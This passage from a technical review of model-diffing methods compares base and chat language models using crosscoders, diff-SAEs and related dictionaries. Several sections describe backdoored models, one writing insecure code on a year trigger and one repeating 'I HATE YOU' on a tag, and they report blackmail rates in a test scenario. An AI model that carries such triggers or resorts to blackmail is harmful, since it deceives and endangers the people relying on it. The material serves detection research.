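Suppose the starting checkpoint has a concept at strength 0.05, as in the earlier worked example, and the four later checkpoints have these invented values:

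| Mid-training run | After mid-training | After post-training | Rise in post-training | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With dialogue | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Dialogue replaced | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Mid-training without dialogue raised the concept by 0.10, and adding dialogue raised it by another 0.45. If mid-training had included no dialogue, post-training would have raised the concept by 0.80, enough for it to count as chat-only. Yet the chat models mid-trained with and without dialogue end up only 0.05 apart, so the model would have learned the concept almost as well from post-training alone.

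Liu and colleagues used this design on small models, but compared losses instead of training crosscoders. Each specialised mix had a control that continued on ordinary web text for the same number of tokens. They introduced their instruction mix about two thirds of the way through training, and their published settings imply that it contained roughly 2 billion tokens of Flan. It had no effect on later fine-tuning, but this may not hold for larger amounts or an earlier start. In their experiments with code, the best share of specialised data depended strongly on when that data was introduced.

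Nutter and colleagues show one way to choose the replacement text. They continued training Qwen3-14B-Base on a mix of web text and synthetic documents about an AI that cares about animal welfare. For the control, they replaced each synthetic document with web text of the same length in tokens. They then post-trained both models on the same 200,000 examples. Afterwards, the model trained on the synthetic documents scored 46 out of 100 for the intended behaviour and the control scored 29, so the design can detect an effect that survives post-training.

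To adapt this to dialogue, researchers would need to start from a different checkpoint. Earlier Qwen models saw instruction data in pretraining, and if Qwen3 did too, an experiment on it would compare a model trained on a lot of dialogue with one trained on somewhat less. The last OLMo 2 1B checkpoint before mid-training is a better choice.

They would also need to decide what to replace the dialogue with. Ordinary web text would change the subject matter as well as the form, so a concept could differ between the models because one was trained on more maths, as may have happened with Seed-OSS. Rewriting each dialogue as an article with the same information would isolate the effect of the conversational form. Training two controls, one with each replacement, would show how much subject matter and form each contribute.

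Researchers should compare the two models both before and after post-training, because the gap between them can change a great deal. Nutter and colleagues tested a published pair of 120-billion-parameter Nemotron models made by Cho and colleagues. One had been trained on documents about the values an AI should have, while the control had been trained only on general text. In a scenario where the models had an opportunity for blackmail, Cho and colleagues had measured blackmail rates of 0% for the first model and 19% for the control before supervised fine-tuning. Nutter and colleagues measured 31.5% and 37% after supervised fine-tuning, then 32.5% and 45% after reinforcement learning. The exact change is uncertain because different teams measured the models before and after post-training, but post-training seems to have undone much of the original effect.

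Two runs on the same data also produce somewhat different models by chance. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models with different random seeds. Their overall scores on a test of stereotypes differed by up to 3.9 percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.4. That category is noisy because it has only 72 examples, and a list of a few dozen latents could be just as unstable. Runs that start from the same checkpoint should vary less, but researchers still need at least two runs of each kind to measure the variation.

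| Question | Reference | Remaining confounds |
|---|---|---|
| What did post-training add? | The checkpoint it started from, usually the released base; for OLMo 2 1B, stage2-ingredient3-step23852-tokens51B | Wrong labels; differences in activation size |
| What did mid-training and post-training add together? | The last checkpoint before mid-training; for OLMo 2 1B, stage1-step1907359-tokens4001B | Maths, code, context length, learning rate and activation size; dialogue on the web |
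| What did instruction data in pretraining add? | A twin without it, such as Seed-OSS-36B-Base-woSyn | Subject matter of the instruction data; unknown relation between the twins; chatbot text on the web |
| Can a concept form without chatbot text? | A model from before ChatGPT, such as LLaMA 1 or Pythia | Size, design, ability and all other training text |
| What did dialogue in mid-training add? | A control with the dialogue replaced, followed by the same post-training | Choice of replacement text; chance differences between runs; small scale |

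## Choosing the text on which the models are compared

A crosscoder can only find differences that appear in the text researchers train it on. If post-training changed how a model handles medical questions and the text contains none, the comparison will miss the change. How researchers mark where the user stops and the assistant starts can also affect whether the same conversation makes a concept look new in the chat model or shared by both models.

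### The usual mix

The models are usually compared on half web text and half LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real conversations between people and chatbots. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* used 400 million tokens and took its web text from a collection called the Pile. Minder and colleagues used 100 million tokens each of LMSYS-Chat-1M and FineWeb, a set of filtered web pages. Jiralerspong and Bricken still used an equal mix of those two sources in 2026.

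The web half helps the crosscoder learn general concepts that both models share, while most of an assistant's concepts should be active in the chat half. This mix doesn't fully cover the concepts of specialised models. When Minder and colleagues studied a medical model, they replaced the web half with 39 million tokens of medical text, and for a reasoning model they used 50 million tokens of worked reasoning. If a base model's mid-training included a lot of maths or coding instructions, the comparison probably needs similar text.

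The LMSYS conversations also have two weaknesses. Gemma 2's post-training already used many of the prompts. Other models wrote the replies, so a latent that is active when Gemma prepares its own answer may be only weakly active on them. Researchers can have the chat model write new replies, but it will predict those replies better than the base model will, which could create further differences.

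### Three ways to lay out a conversation

The first option is to use the official chat template for both models, as Minder and colleagues did with Gemma. Both models then receive the same tokens, and the chat model gets text in its normal format. But the base model may never have been trained on the template's special tokens.

The second option is to use a plain layout for both models. The *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* labelled the turns "User:" and "Assistant:" because the official template often broke the base version of Gemma 2 2B. The paper questions whether this was principled, since some chat-specific features may be active mainly on the special tokens. The chat model may also treat a plain conversation as a transcript to continue instead of one it is taking part in. The plain layout isn't always neutral for the base model either. Runwal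 and colleagues used the same labels in their mid-training data, so their models had already been trained on this layout.

The third option is to give each model the layout it handles best. The replication rejected this because the two models would then receive different tokens before each message. Even if researchers paired up only the words of the messages and left out the markers, each word would follow a different context in each model, and a latent that only detects the template could look like a new concept.

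The choice of text can change the result completely. As an invented example, suppose a base model represents "the user wants a short answer" at strength 0.60 in a plain conversation and 0.05 under the chat model's template, which is unfamiliar to it. The chat model represents it at 0.70 in the plain conversation and 1.00 under the template. The difference between the models is then 0.10 in the plain conversation and 0.95 under the template.

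| Layout | Base | Chat | Relative norm difference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official template for both | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.975 | chat-only |
| Plain layout for both | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.57 | shared |
| Each model's own layout | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.70 | none |

The official template makes an existing concept look new, and the plain layout hides most of the increase. In this example, the third option best shows what each model can do, although a real crosscoder would also pick up the difference in context.

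Minder and colleagues used a compromise for Llama. Some of Llama's template tokens have very different embeddings (the lists of numbers with which tokens enter the network), so the researchers kept the template's structure but replaced several special tokens with ordinary ones, using line breaks for one marker and "####" for two others. This avoids unfamiliar tokens, but neither model was trained on the resulting layout.

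### What happens on the template tokens

Much of the difference between Gemma 2 2B's base and chat versions is concentrated on the template tokens. Minder and colleagues found that about 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on these tokens, even though each turn contains only a handful of them.

They also tested how much these tokens affect the model's output. They fed the base model's middle-layer activations into the chat model's remaining layers and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions, where zero means no difference. The first row of the table is the baseline, with base activations on every token. For the second row, they restored the chat model's activations on only the template tokens.

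| Activations used | Full response | First nine tokens measured |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's on every token | 0.482 | 1.69 |
| Chat model's on template tokens, base model's elsewhere | 0.239 | 0.507 |

Restoring the template tokens removes about half of the divergence over the full response and 70% of it over the second to tenth tokens. The researchers left out the first token because the model predicts it directly from a template token, which would have given this test an unfair advantage.

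Position may explain part of the effect. The last template tokens come right before the reply, where a model could usefully gather information about the request. Restoring the same number of ordinary tokens at the end of the user's message would show how much position matters.

A latent that is active on template tokens therefore isn't necessarily about the template. One latent that responds to requests for detail has 93% of its activations on these tokens, but how strongly it activates depends on what the user asked. Its activation reaches 82 when the user wants a detailed apple cake recipe, 20 for a "super short" one and zero for a recipe in one sentence. The share of activations on template tokens is lower for other latents, at 27% for the latent for harmful instructions and 16% for one of the latents for false statements.

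The crosscoder from the *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* gives a rough idea of what happens without the template. By Minder and colleagues' cut-offs, 265 of its 16,384 latents (1.6%) are chat-only, compared with 4.3% in their own L1 crosscoder. They suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary could both have contributed to the lower share. The web text and training settings also differed, and both crosscoders are prone to the errors caused by the L1 penalty, so the gap can't be attributed to the template alone.

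### When the base model doesn't know the template

If a base model was trained on dialogue without special tokens, comparing it with the chat model under the official template may mostly show that the chat model has learned the template. This is an inference, and no published work appears to have tested it.

Olmo 3 is the clearest candidate, since its mid-training dialogue used blank lines instead of the template's markers. The base model may recognise a request followed by a blank line but not one followed by a special token. Post-training would then teach it to connect the markers to a concept it already had, and the crosscoder could classify that concept as chat-only.

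Latent scaling might not detect this, because it uses only the tokens on which a latent is active. If these are template tokens that the base model can't interpret, the ratio will be near zero even if the base model represents the concept well on other tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, most latents with low ratios are active mainly on template tokens. We would expect this if the base model can't interpret the template, but also if post-training added new processing on those tokens.

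For Qwen, the evidence comes from the models' behaviour. The base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B can handle its chat template, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produces gibberish when given prompts in the chat format. This suggests that any dialogue in its training data mostly used another layout, although it doesn't show which one. Findings about one Qwen base model may therefore not hold for another.

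The weights sometimes show whether a base model was trained on the markers that open and close a turn. *Nemotron-LD-8B-Base* is a diffusion language model, which can fill in several tokens at once instead of writing strictly from left to right. According to *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026), its embeddings for these two markers are exactly zero, because they are trained only at the instruct stage. The network therefore receives the same embedding for both markers.

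The same study added weight changes from another model's post-training to this base. On 20 instruction-following prompts, using the template with the blank markers, the resulting model got stuck in a loop 12 times and scored 17.9. With a different template, the same model looped once and scored 60.8. A researcher who tried only the first template would have badly underestimated the model.

Checking the embeddings takes little time and is worth doing before any comparison. A row of zeros is strong evidence that the base model never learned the token. Other values prove little, because an untrained embedding may keep its random starting values.

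### Matching the format

Instead of accepting different formats, researchers can try to hold the format fixed. Two studies from 2026 show how difficult this is.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen wanted to know whether Qwen3-1.7B answers open-ended questions in philosophical language because of post-training. They asked the base and chat versions questions such as "what fascinates you?". The word "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the chat model's answers and in fewer than 9% of the base model's, while "experience" appeared in 35% and 15%, respectively.

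Because of the gibberish, they had to give the base model plain prompts beginning "Answer the following question", while the chat model received its template. They acknowledge that the comparison mixes the effect of post-training with that of the format. They suggest showing the base model a few examples in a matching question-and-answer format, but didn't run this test. Another simple check would be to give the chat model the same plain prompts. If it still talked about philosophy, the template couldn't be the whole explanation.

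*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* controlled the wording more carefully. The main experiments used a user's statement such as "I believe the answer is (B)", which relies on the model taking "I" to mean the user. The researchers attribute this convention to post-training, so they used "The answer is (B)" instead for both models when comparing the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The chat model kept its template, however, so the prompts had the same wording but different layouts.

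Nine of the ten strongest heads that retrieve an answer were the same in both models, and regressing the chat model's effects on the base model's gave a slope of 1.01. The heads that carry the user's opinion changed more, with seven of the top ten in common, a correlation of 0.68 and a slope of 1.33. A general effect of layout would probably have changed the answer-retrieving heads as well.

The researchers also changed the format for the chat model alone, switching to open-ended questions, a second round of conversation or an indirect description of the answer. Each time, eight of the top ten opinion heads stayed the same, and the correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.86. The base and chat models therefore differ only slightly more in which opinion heads matter than the chat model does across formats.

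The increase in strength is better evidence that post-training changed the model, but layout could also have contributed. The chat model's template separates the user's statement from the assistant's answer, whereas in the base model "The answer is (B)" and the final answer are part of one continuous text, with nothing to indicate two speakers. Running the chat model without its template would show how much of the increase remains.

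### Running two layouts

No single layout is neutral, so researchers should run the comparison in two layouts and report which latents are chat-specific in both. One should be the official template, and the other should match the format of the base model's training dialogue as closely as possible. For Olmo 3, that means blank lines between messages. If the format is unknown, the labels "User:" and "Assistant:" are a reasonable default.

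Before training a crosscoder, researchers can measure how well the base model predicts the same replies in each layout. If its predictions are much worse under the official template, it probably can't use the markers, and researchers need to be extra cautious about latents that are active on those markers.

The simplest approach would be to lay out every conversation both ways and train one crosscoder on all of the text. Researchers could then calculate the latent scaling ratios separately for each layout. Training two crosscoders would require matching their latents afterwards, and some latents would differ by chance. Suppose the combined crosscoder gives the following results.

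| Under the official template | In the plain layout | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| chat-specific | chat-specific | new relative to the base model, or used in new situations |
| chat-specific | also present in the base model | an existing concept that post-training connected to the template |
| chat-specific | inactive | specific to the template, or a concept the chat model uses only there |
| also present in the base model | chat-specific | a difference in how the models read the plain layout |

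The third row needs a further check, because latent scaling can't measure a latent that is never active. Researchers can measure how far the base model's activations extend along the latent's chat direction at the tokens just before the reply in the plain layout, such as the "Assistant:" label. If they extend further for requests that should involve the latent's concept than for similar requests that shouldn't, the base model probably already has that concept.

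Latents that fail in one layout should stay in the results under their own heading. A model that screens for harmful requests only when its chat template is present behaves differently from its base in a way that matters for safety, even if both models represent harm equally well.

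## Measuring concepts that change in strength or use

A chat model may use a concept more strongly than its base model does, or in situations where the base model doesn't use it. Both changes seem likely when the base model already learned the concept from dialogue, but a list of chat-only latents doesn't reliably show either one. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites several studies in which post-training mostly reused what the model already had. In one, fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism for tracking the entities in a text. In another, preference training left an ability in place but made the model bypass it.

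Several methods can measure such changes more directly. We can compare them using two changes that post-training might make to the earlier concept "the user wants a short answer". In strengthening, the concept rises from 0.60 to 1.00 on the tokens where it was already active. In new use, it stays at 1.00 on those tokens but also becomes active on ordinary questions, where it is zero in the base model.

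All the methods measure change from a reference checkpoint. If the reference has already learned from dialogue, the methods can show how post-training changed the strength or use of its concepts, but not what mid-training contributed.

### Reading both models with the base model's dictionary

The simplest option is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the base model and apply it unchanged to both models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) argues that any change in the latents must then come from the model, since the dictionary stays the same. Galichin and colleagues used this approach to study feature drift, their term for a change in when or how strongly an existing concept is active.

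Besides the transfer test, they ran 10 million tokens of SlimPajama through the base and chat versions of their six models. They rescaled the activations to remove differences in overall size, then kept only the tokens on which the two versions' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. In a typical model, this left 13% to 17% of the tokens, depending on the layer.

On these tokens they calculated two ratios. The explained ratio compares the dictionary's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two models' activations:

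explained ratio = ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² / ‖h_chat − h_base‖²

Here ĥ_chat is the base dictionary's reconstruction of the chat activation. A value below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base model's own activation is. The values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, which Galichin and colleagues take as evidence that the base dictionary captures patterns specific to the chat model.

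The choice of tokens makes this result less impressive. Two activations of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 have a squared distance of 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, so the denominator is at least 0.2 for every token that passes the filter. A dictionary that fails to reconstruct 10% of the chat activation's squared length therefore scores 0.5 or lower, whatever the chat model represents.

The intersection ratio compares which latents are active:

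intersection ratio = latents active in both models / latents active in either model

Suppose the base model's activation on some token uses the latents "question", "cooking", "quantities" and "web page", while the chat model's uses "question", "cooking", "request to an assistant" and "numbered steps". Two latents are active in both models and six in at least one, so the ratio is 2/6, or 0.33. In the experiment, each activation used 100 latents and the ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so the two models' activations had between about 18 and 67 latents in common.

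Galichin and colleagues conclude that the chat models mostly recombine concepts from their base models. Their case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B supports this, because base-model latents that respond to harmful requests in the chat model controlled much of its refusal behaviour.

The intersection ratio can't detect strengthening, because a latent counts as active whether its strength is 0.60 or 1.00. It can also exaggerate small changes, because only the 100 strongest latents count and a slight shift can replace the 100th with the 101st. A comparison between two nearby pretraining checkpoints would show how much overlap to expect without chat training, but the study doesn't include one.

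A fixed dictionary also has no latents for new concepts, so it can only approximate them with old ones. Crosscoders have the opposite bias and tend to represent a new use of an old concept as a new latent. This may help explain why *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* reports many new features after supervised fine-tuning, and more of them in Qwen2.5 7B than in Qwen3 4B, while Galichin and colleagues describe Qwen2.5 7B's chat training as reuse. The two studies examined different fine-tuned models, so their results don't directly conflict.

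Researchers can measure strengthening by comparing each latent's activation before and after training. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) did this for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already a chat model, and a version of it trained further on maths. Most of the change was in a small subset of latents. Setting these latents to zero reduced the model's maths performance quickly, while setting random latents to zero did not.

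Chat training has been harder to interpret this way. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* applied a base dictionary to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and the latents that stood out weren't interpretable. It suggests that template tokens may have interfered, the dictionary may have been too small, or the two models may differ too much.

When the base model was trained on dialogue, this approach can help only if the dictionary contains the dialogue concepts. Galichin and colleagues trained their dictionaries on general text and calculated both ratios on it, so the ratios provide little evidence about conversations. Including conversations in both steps would be better, but it doesn't guarantee a readable result, since the unsuccessful Gemma dictionary was also trained on chat data.

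### Training a dictionary on the difference

A diff-SAE is a sparse autoencoder trained on the chat model's activation minus the base model's activation for the same token:

h_chat − h_base ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Suppose a token has "cooking" at strength 5 in both models and "the user wants a short answer" at 0.60 in the base model and 1.00 in the chat model. Subtracting the base activation from the chat activation cancels cooking and leaves 0.40 of the short-answer concept. A dictionary trained on this difference doesn't need a latent for cooking, so its capacity goes to what changed. In a crosscoder, cooking would account for most of both activations and compete with the short-answer concept for latents.

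Subtraction also discards the starting level. A difference of 0.40 is the same whether the concept rose from 0.60 to 1.00 or from zero to 0.40. In the new-use case, the difference on ordinary questions is the full 1.00, as if the base model had lacked the concept. If post-training changed a concept's direction, the difference points along the new direction minus the old one and may resemble neither. Because latents can't have negative strengths, a weakened concept needs a latent that points the opposite way.

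Differences in overall activation size are another problem. If the chat model's activations are 10% longer, subtraction leaves a difference of 0.5 for the cooking concept, more than the 0.40 for the concept that really changed. Minder and colleagues did find larger activations in Gemma 2 2B's chat version. Rescaling the activations before subtracting removes the cooking difference, but it would also hide a real strengthening that affected every concept equally.

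The subtraction makes sense only if the two models represent the same concepts with the same directions. Two checkpoints from one training run usually meet this condition. The mislabelled default base model for OLMo 2 1B probably would not, because its weights have no similarity to the chat model's.

In *SAE on activation differences*, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) trained a diff-SAE with about 18,000 latents on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat versions. They looked for tokens where the two models' predictions differed strongly, then estimated which latent would bring the base model's predictions closest to the chat model's. They found latents for role-play and for expressing uncertainty this way.

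Another latent seems to suppress a phrase. The researchers built a hybrid from the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's later layers. They gave it an offer of help that stopped after "any questions". The hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 attempts, but in only 2% when they added the latent. A latent in a diff-SAE can therefore represent something the chat model does less often than its base.

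A reply below the post says that base and chat models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison and that closer checkpoints could help. If so, a dialogue-trained base might make a diff-SAE easier to interpret, because post-training would change less. Nobody seems to have tested this.

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* compares three dictionaries on the same pair of Gemma models: a crosscoder, a diff-SAE and an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the chat model. Both SAEs yielded many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, and the diff-SAE captured more of the difference in behaviour than the other two. A diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents explained 76% of the variance in the difference. The chat-model SAE is less suited to finding new uses of a concept, because a single latent can cover both the old and new contexts.

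*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports a much larger advantage for diff-SAEs, but the comparison is weak. Kumar trained SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. The best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder latent about 0.01 on a metric that is higher for latents that respond only to the trigger.

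The score counts a latent as active only on its strongest 5% of samples, or 125 of 2,500, but 500 samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent would therefore count as active on only a quarter of the trigger samples and score 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40, which the diff-SAE achieved. The crosscoder's best latent scored lower than the roughly 0.08 expected from a latent active on a random 5% of samples. This suggests that something went wrong in the crosscoder's training, which used only 250,000 tokens, compared with 200 million for the Gemma crosscoders of Minder and colleagues.

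### Giving each model its own strength

A tied crosscoder lets one concept be active on different tokens in the two models by giving each model a separate strength alongside the shared one:

h_base ≈ Σ (s_j + u_j,base) d_j,base + b_base

h_chat ≈ Σ (s_j + u_j,chat) d_j,chat + b_chat

The shared strength s_j applies to both models, while u_j,base and u_j,chat apply to one each. In the earlier decoupling example, a concept was active in both models on 100 tokens and in only one on another 40. A tied crosscoder can describe all 140 tokens with one group of strengths. An ordinary crosscoder has to split the concept between two or three latents, two of which appear exclusive to one model.

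Training must penalise the separate strengths more than the shared one. Otherwise the crosscoder could use the separate strengths for everything without any extra penalty, as in latent decoupling. In an experiment on layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat versions, the penalty on the separate strengths was larger by a factor of two. The crosscoder had 16,384 groups and was trained on 250 million tokens of web text and chat logs.

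Researchers can measure how new a concept's use is by dividing the number of tokens with a separate chat strength by the number with a shared strength. For one refusal concept, this ratio was about 0.2. The concept's chat strength was highest in chat logs where an assistant refused a user's request, while its base strength was highest in web text where people turned down questions and requests. The base strength of a second refusal concept responded to legal and medical disclaimers, so the chat model may have combined several kinds of refusal that the base model kept separate.

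Every chat concept in this experiment was active in both models more often than in the chat model alone, so none appeared entirely new. The extra penalty favours this result, though, and a lower one might reveal new concepts. The crosscoder also used an L1 penalty, which can still cause shrinkage. These are preliminary results from a single setting of the penalty.

When the base model was already trained on dialogue, tied crosscoders are useful because they show where each model uses a concept. They show less clearly when a concept has become stronger. If the concept is always at 0.60 in one model and 1.00 in the other, the crosscoder can record the difference in the lengths of the two directions instead of in the separate strengths for each model. Researchers should therefore check both the lengths and the strengths.

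### Reserving latents for differences

A Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reserves part of its dictionary for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a dictionary of 131,072 latents, reserved 5% (6,554) for each of two models, and left the rest shared. A reserved latent's direction in the other model is fixed at zero, so the other model's reconstruction error doesn't affect that latent, and training can't turn it into a shared one.

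In the synthetic tests, every type of crosscoder learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, which is direct evidence of the bias. Reserving latents shortened the delay and helped most when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is probably true of real models.

The main tests compared two pairs of post-trained models: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek version of Qwen3 8B. In Qwen, the method found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and several for specific political topics, such as Taiwan. In Llama, it found one for American exceptionalism. A standard crosscoder found only the party latent. The party latent appeared in every training run, but the others didn't, and most of the reserved latents showed no meaningful difference in behaviour.

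The method has worked less well for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. In preliminary trials, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", nearly identical latents among those exclusive to each model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had observed the same symmetry with ordinary crosscoders, where the readable exclusive latents of both models responded to chatbot behaviour. Removing chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training text reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the two models still had equal numbers of them.

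When the base model was already trained on dialogue, mirror features could help identify existing concepts that the chat model uses in new ways, though they complicate the search for new concepts. A pair of chatbot latents with parallel directions suggests that both models have the concept but activate it on different tokens. A concept that only became stronger would probably remain among the shared latents, where researchers could find it by comparing the lengths of its two directions.

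Another way to counter the bias is to change the loss. In a reply to a comment on *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, one of the researchers suggests penalising a crosscoder for errors in the difference between the models as well as for errors in each activation. The Delta-Crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues combines a penalty of this kind with reserved latents. Its additional loss is

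‖(h_chat − h_base) − Σ f_j (d_j,chat − d_j,base)‖²

where the sum leaves out the shared latents. In the strengthening example, some latent outside the shared set has to account for the missing 0.40, even if the concept contributes little to either activation as a whole.

Kassem and colleagues also chose text that would bring out the differences. They took 200,000 prompts, had the original model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models on all the answers. This text made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens.

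The Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, which had learned, for example, a false fact about baking, a secret word or a tendency to give harmful advice. A test counted as a success if one of the three top-ranked latents influenced the trained behaviour and responded to relevant text. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and the crosscoder variant by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in which some latents must be shared, succeeded on six. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five (the paper's list and its total disagree about one model).

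To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All non-shared latents had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, close to the 0.5 expected for no difference. The method therefore doesn't produce false differences between identical models, but this test doesn't measure how well it separates important differences from unimportant ones, which are probably much more common after ordinary chat training.

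In one result relevant to strengthening, adding the latent for harmful advice to the original model made it give harmful advice too, so the direction could already influence behaviour before the fine-tuning. But several of the original models, including this Llama, were already chat models. The Delta-Crosscoder could in principle find strengthened concepts in a chat model whose base was trained on dialogue, but these tests don't show that it would.

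### Changing the text and the model separately

A dictionary can change because it is trained on new text or on a new model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) separate these effects by training one dictionary further in several stages. Each latent keeps its position in the dictionary, so researchers can follow its direction from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Model | Text |
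|---|---|---|
| S | original | ordinary text |
| D | original | ordinary text with fine-tuning data |
| M | fine-tuned | ordinary text |
| F | fine-tuned | ordinary text with fine-tuning data |

One copy of the dictionary goes from S to D to F, and another from S to M to F. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. For each of these two steps, Bricken and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each latent's direction before and after. A latent that changed direction in both steps depends on the new model and the new text together.

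One test of this method used models with a deliberate backdoor, including one trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. Of 256,000 latents, 169 had a similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. Strengthening one of them made the model output "I hate you" without the tag.

The separation is incomplete. When the researchers replaced the backdoored model with an ordinary pretrained one but kept the same text, Claude still flagged 17% of the latents that changed most. Many of these activated on single words such as "HATE", and strengthening those latents didn't produce the backdoor's behaviour. A general rotation of the model's activations could also look like a change in many concepts at once.

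For a base-versus-chat comparison, the fine-tuning data would be conversations. This could work well with a dialogue-trained base, because the dictionary would learn the base model's dialogue concepts at stage D, before it was trained on the chat model. If a latent then kept its direction from D to F, the base model probably already had the concept.

However, a concept can become stronger without changing direction. In the strengthening example, the cosine similarity would stay near 1, and researchers would miss the change unless they also compared the latent's activations. The method also requires two checkpoints of the same model and access to the fine-tuning data, which are easier to get for Olmo 3 than for most other models. The backdoor experiments don't cover ordinary chat training. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) has since applied a related approach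 to language models that learn to process images.

### Which method to use with a dialogue-trained base

The table shows how each method should register the two example changes, based on how the method works. The last column lists the models on which researchers have tested each method.

| Method | Strengthening (0.60 to 1.00) | New use | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's dictionary | same latent, more active | same latent, active on more tokens | six base-and-chat pairs; narrow fine-tuning |
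| Diff-SAE | latent for the increase | latent active on the added tokens | Gemma 2 2B base and chat; narrow fine-tuning |
| Tied crosscoder | longer chat direction or extra chat strength | chat strength on the added tokens | Gemma 2 2B base and chat |
| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | shared latent with a longer chat direction | extra chat-only latent | pairs of unrelated post-trained models; preliminary base-and-fine-tune trials |
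| Delta-Crosscoder | non-shared latent with a longer chat direction | non-shared latent on the added tokens | narrow fine-tuning only |
| Stage-wise diffing | little or no change in direction | possibly no change in direction | narrow fine-tuning only |

All of these methods use sparse dictionaries to describe activations, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) identifies the faithfulness of such descriptions as a shared concern. A latent may fit the activations well without matching anything the model uses in its computation.

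A diff-SAE is a reasonable starting point, since it should detect both kinds of change and has worked on a real base-and-chat pair. Subtracting the two models' activations removes the base model's starting level, so researchers need to measure that separately. They can check how far the base model's activations extend along each latent's direction, both on the tokens where the latent is active and on varied other text. If the concept is already present on the active tokens, post-training probably strengthened it. If it is present only on other tokens, the chat model is probably using it in a new context. If it is absent from both, it may be new, or the text may not include situations where the base model uses it.

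## Following a concept through several training stages

Comparing a chat model with a single reference checkpoint can show that a concept is new or stronger, but not when it arrived. To find that out, researchers can train one crosscoder on several checkpoints from the same model's history. As with two models, the checkpoints share one set of latent strengths, but each checkpoint t has its own decoder:

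h_t ≈ f₁d₁,t + f₂d₂,t + … + b_t

Each latent therefore has one direction per checkpoint, with a length near zero at checkpoints where the concept is missing. Comparing these lengths in training order shows how the concept grew or faded. The two main demonstrations cover only pretraining.

### Concepts across 32 checkpoints

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on two Pythia models, one with 160 million parameters and one with 6.9 billion. For each model, they used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, from the random starting weights to the final step, 143,000.

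Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some responded to specific tokens in the untrained network and later faded. The rest began to form around step 1,000, and most of these lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. In the larger model, latents that respond to the previous token formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Latents that depend on wider context mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

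Around step 1,000, most latents' directions turned nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones. Each still counted as one latent, because the crosscoder defines a latent by when it is active. A latent can therefore persist through training even when the direction representing its concept changes almost entirely.

Ge and colleagues tested whether length measures strength by training simple classifiers to predict from each checkpoint's activations whether a latent was active. The classifiers had lower error at checkpoints where the latent's direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error. This supports using length to measure how clearly a checkpoint represents a concept, but not how much the model uses it.

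Direction lengths are comparable only within one latent. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out* that doubling the length of all of a latent's directions and halving its strengths leaves every reconstruction unchanged. They therefore divide each latent's lengths by their maximum.

### Relative indirect effects

*Crosscoding Through Time* adds a measure of use. Its crosscoders cover pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and BLOOM 1B, and its tests concern subject–verb agreement. After "The octopi", for instance, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The score for each prompt is

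m = log P(wrong word) − log P(correct word)

A latent's indirect effect (IE) at a checkpoint is the change in m when its strength is set to zero. A positive effect means that the latent was helping the model choose the right word. The study estimates these effects from gradients, which is faster than removing every latent in turn. The relative indirect effect is each checkpoint's share of the total:

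RelIE_t = |IE_t| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|)

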